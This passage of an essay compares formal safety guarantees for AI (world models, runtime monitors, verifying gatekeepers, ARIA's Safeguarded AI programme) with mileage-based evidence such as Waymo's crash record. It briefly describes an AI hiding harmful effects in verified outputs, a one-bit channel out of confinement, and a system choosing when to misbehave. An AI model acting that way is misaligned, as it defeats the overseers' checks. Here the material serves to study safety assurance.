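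Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing can find failures but cannot show that none remain. Users found ways around ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, despite months of evaluation beforehand. They compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better engineering theory later cut the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade.

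The proposal aims for a quantified bound on risk, according to Martínez Suñé, who now works on the British programme described below. A proof might show, for example, that the chance of a harmful outcome is below 1%. Martínez Suñé was replying to one of the critics who take the proposal to promise a failure rate of zero.

The critics' best argument is that nobody has a good enough world model for most of the harms that matter. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* quotes one critic who points out that the formal guarantee for the Perseverance Mars lander covered only its software. Nobody had proved that the craft would land safely, or even that a faulty transistor would not stop the computer. Biology is even harder to model. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says that one kind of proposal would take something like a thousand years of progress in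 microbiology, because scientists don't yet know what much of the genetic material in the human body does.

The advocates' best reply is that a model can be true without being exact. A model that only sets an upper limit of 50 degrees on a temperature is correct whether the temperature turns out to be 20 or 49, and that limit may be all the proof needs. Similarly, the proof in the RSS example holds for any braking by the front car up to the limit of 8 m/s², so there is no need to predict how hard the car will brake.

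Advocates would also add a monitor that compares the world with the model while the system runs and hands over to a simpler backup controller if the two diverge. A critic in the comments on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* writes that such monitoring is an excellent idea but would be "entirely pointless" if there really were a guarantee. The complaint about the word "guarantee" is fair, but the design still makes sense because the monitor checks the assumptions on which the proof depends. In the braking example, a backup controller could brake harder. It could do much less about a harm that is already irreversible when the monitor detects it.

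The dispute therefore depends on whether anyone can find limits that are both true and tight enough to be useful. This is plausible for a car's brakes, because friction limits how fast a car can stop. But the only certain claim about a newly designed molecule may be that it could be deadly, and a system that had to act on that claim could never make anything new. The advocates have the stronger case on machines and infrastructure, and the critics on harms that work through the human body. Harms that work through human beliefs look just as hard to model, because researchers are poor at predicting what a persuasive conversation will make people do.

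David Dalrymple partly accepts this division. In *Alignment with Awakening*, a July 2026 interview with The Cognitive Revolution, he suggested protecting people from engineered diseases by verifying that a robotic factory makes only protective equipment. This wouldn't require proving that a genetic sequence is harmless.

Another objection is that a highly capable AI could hide harmful effects in a solution that passes the verifier. Dalrymple proposes giving a confined system only problems with exactly one correct solution, so that it can choose only whether to answer. He estimates that tasks of this kind generate 5 to 12% of GDP. The restriction closes most of the channel, but the system can still send one bit by refusing to answer, as Lampson's service could by refusing a job.

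### The British programme in 2026

The largest test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme run by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Dalrymple started it to show that AI could do valuable work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees, and to build an international consensus that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies its outputs.

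Both aims have changed. In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the part of the programme that would have trained specialised AI models to write the proofs. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that ordinary frontier models had improved faster than he expected and would probably soon be able to do much of this work. The £18 million set aside for the specialised models went to software tools for modelling and verification. Nora Ammann, who has since succeeded Dalrymple as director, writes in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan of May 2026, that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

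ARIA also dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and is now funding eight projects in cybersecurity, according to the programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*. The first-round projects will run to completion. One of them has built mathematical models of the medicine supply chain, based on interviews with more than 80 people in the industry.

ARIA attributes the change to the speed of AI progress and the urgency of cyber-defence, so the change is not evidence that proofs about physical systems have failed. But it moves the programme towards software, where an accurate model is easiest to write, and leaves the critics' main objection largely untested. In July, Dalrymple said there was nothing yet for outsiders to try, but expected useful tools for modelling physical systems by the end of 2027, when the programme ends.

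AI may make the proofs much easier to produce, but people will still have to check whether the assumptions are true. Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on those assumptions and on the specifications.

### How many miles are enough

An outcome guarantee needs no model of traffic. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. American drivers were causing about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If a driverless car had the same death rate, the chance of no deaths in *n* miles would be

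e^(−1.09 × *n* / 100,000,000).

This falls to 5% when *n* is about 275 million. A developer whose cars have driven 275 million miles without a death can therefore state with 95% confidence that the cars' death rate is below the human one. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. By the same method, one death along the way raises the required distance to about 435 million miles.

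Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues used similar arithmetic to argue against relying on mileage at all. They thought the public would accept driverless cars only if the cars were a thousand times safer than human drivers, which would take about 30 billion miles to show. Any change to the planning software would mean driving those miles again.

Both demands seem too strict. A car with half the human death rate would already save many lives, and a small software change probably leaves most of the car's behaviour the same. But a driving record describes the software version that produced it, so a developer that regularly updates its cars has a record averaged over many versions.

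### Waymo's record

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has now driven almost exactly the distance that Kalra and Paddock calculated. In September 2026 it reported that in 271 million driverless miles its cars had 841 fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82%, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026).

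These figures imply about 185 injury crashes for Waymo, compared with about 1,026 for human drivers over the same distance. Allowing for chance alone, the reduction is between roughly 79% and 85%. A bigger uncertainty is whether the human drivers in the comparison faced similar roads and traffic.

An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also favoured Waymo. Over about 50 million miles, it found 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% lower than the 4.06 for human drivers (TechSpot, *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, 2026). Austin seems to have been an exception, judging by the title of Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026). In *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, the motoring journalist Hughes (2026) warns that crash data on driverless cars are much harder to sort through than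 data on human drivers.

The record is much less informative about deaths. At the rate Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would cause about three deaths in 271 million miles, too few for a precise comparison.

The injury count is better evidence than a proof about following distances for someone deciding whether to take a Waymo across town, because it includes injuries from slippery roads, misread signs and every other cause that a model might omit.

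### Into the construction closure

On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on Highway 101 near San Francisco (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). On a different freeway, a Waymo tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". The department said the cars had repeatedly entered construction zones despite earlier corrective action (Paoletto, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026).

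Waymo then paused freeway rides everywhere, which affected five of its operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). This was the second time that year that safety problems had halted its freeway rides in California (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

Waymo said the incidents near the construction site involved no injuries or collisions, so they did not add to its count of injury crashes, however dangerous they were. The RSS rule on following distance might not have prevented them, since a car alone in a closed lane has no car ahead to keep its distance from.

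An average can also hide a serious weakness in a rare situation. Suppose that one mile in 100,000 runs through a closed construction zone, and that Waymo's injury crash rate there is 100 times its usual rate of 0.68 per million miles, or about 18 times the average human rate. In 271 million miles, the cars would have driven only 2,710 miles in such zones, with an expected 0.18 injury crashes. The chance of no injury crashes there would be 83%, and the overall reduction would still be 82%.

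While such zones stay rare, they add little to the total harm, which is a good reason to take the average seriously. But if they grew to make up one mile in 100, the overall injury rate would double, and nobody could have predicted this from the past record. Calculations like Kalra and Paddock's also treat each mile as an independent trial, but cars running the same software can all make the same mistake, as the three cars on Highway 101 apparently did.

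Human drivers can change their behaviour too, for example by becoming more aggressive as they get used to driverless cars, as Dalrymple and colleagues suggest. If hard braking became ten times as common, a record from calmer traffic would no longer be a reliable guide. The RSS proof would still hold as long as nobody braked harder than 8 m/s², because it covers every case within its limits, however frequent. If a few drivers began braking at 10 m/s², the proof would fail, but the injury rate might hardly change.

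An operator can keep a system's past record relevant by restricting the system to the conditions under which the record was set. California did something like this when it barred Waymo from freeways but still allowed it on city streets. This works for faults that depend on the type of road, but not for a system that chooses when to misbehave. If a car drove perfectly until one particular passenger got in, 275 million safe miles with other passengers would put no upper bound on the risk of that trip. Nothing suggests that Waymo's cars behave this way, but AI control has to allow for systems that might.
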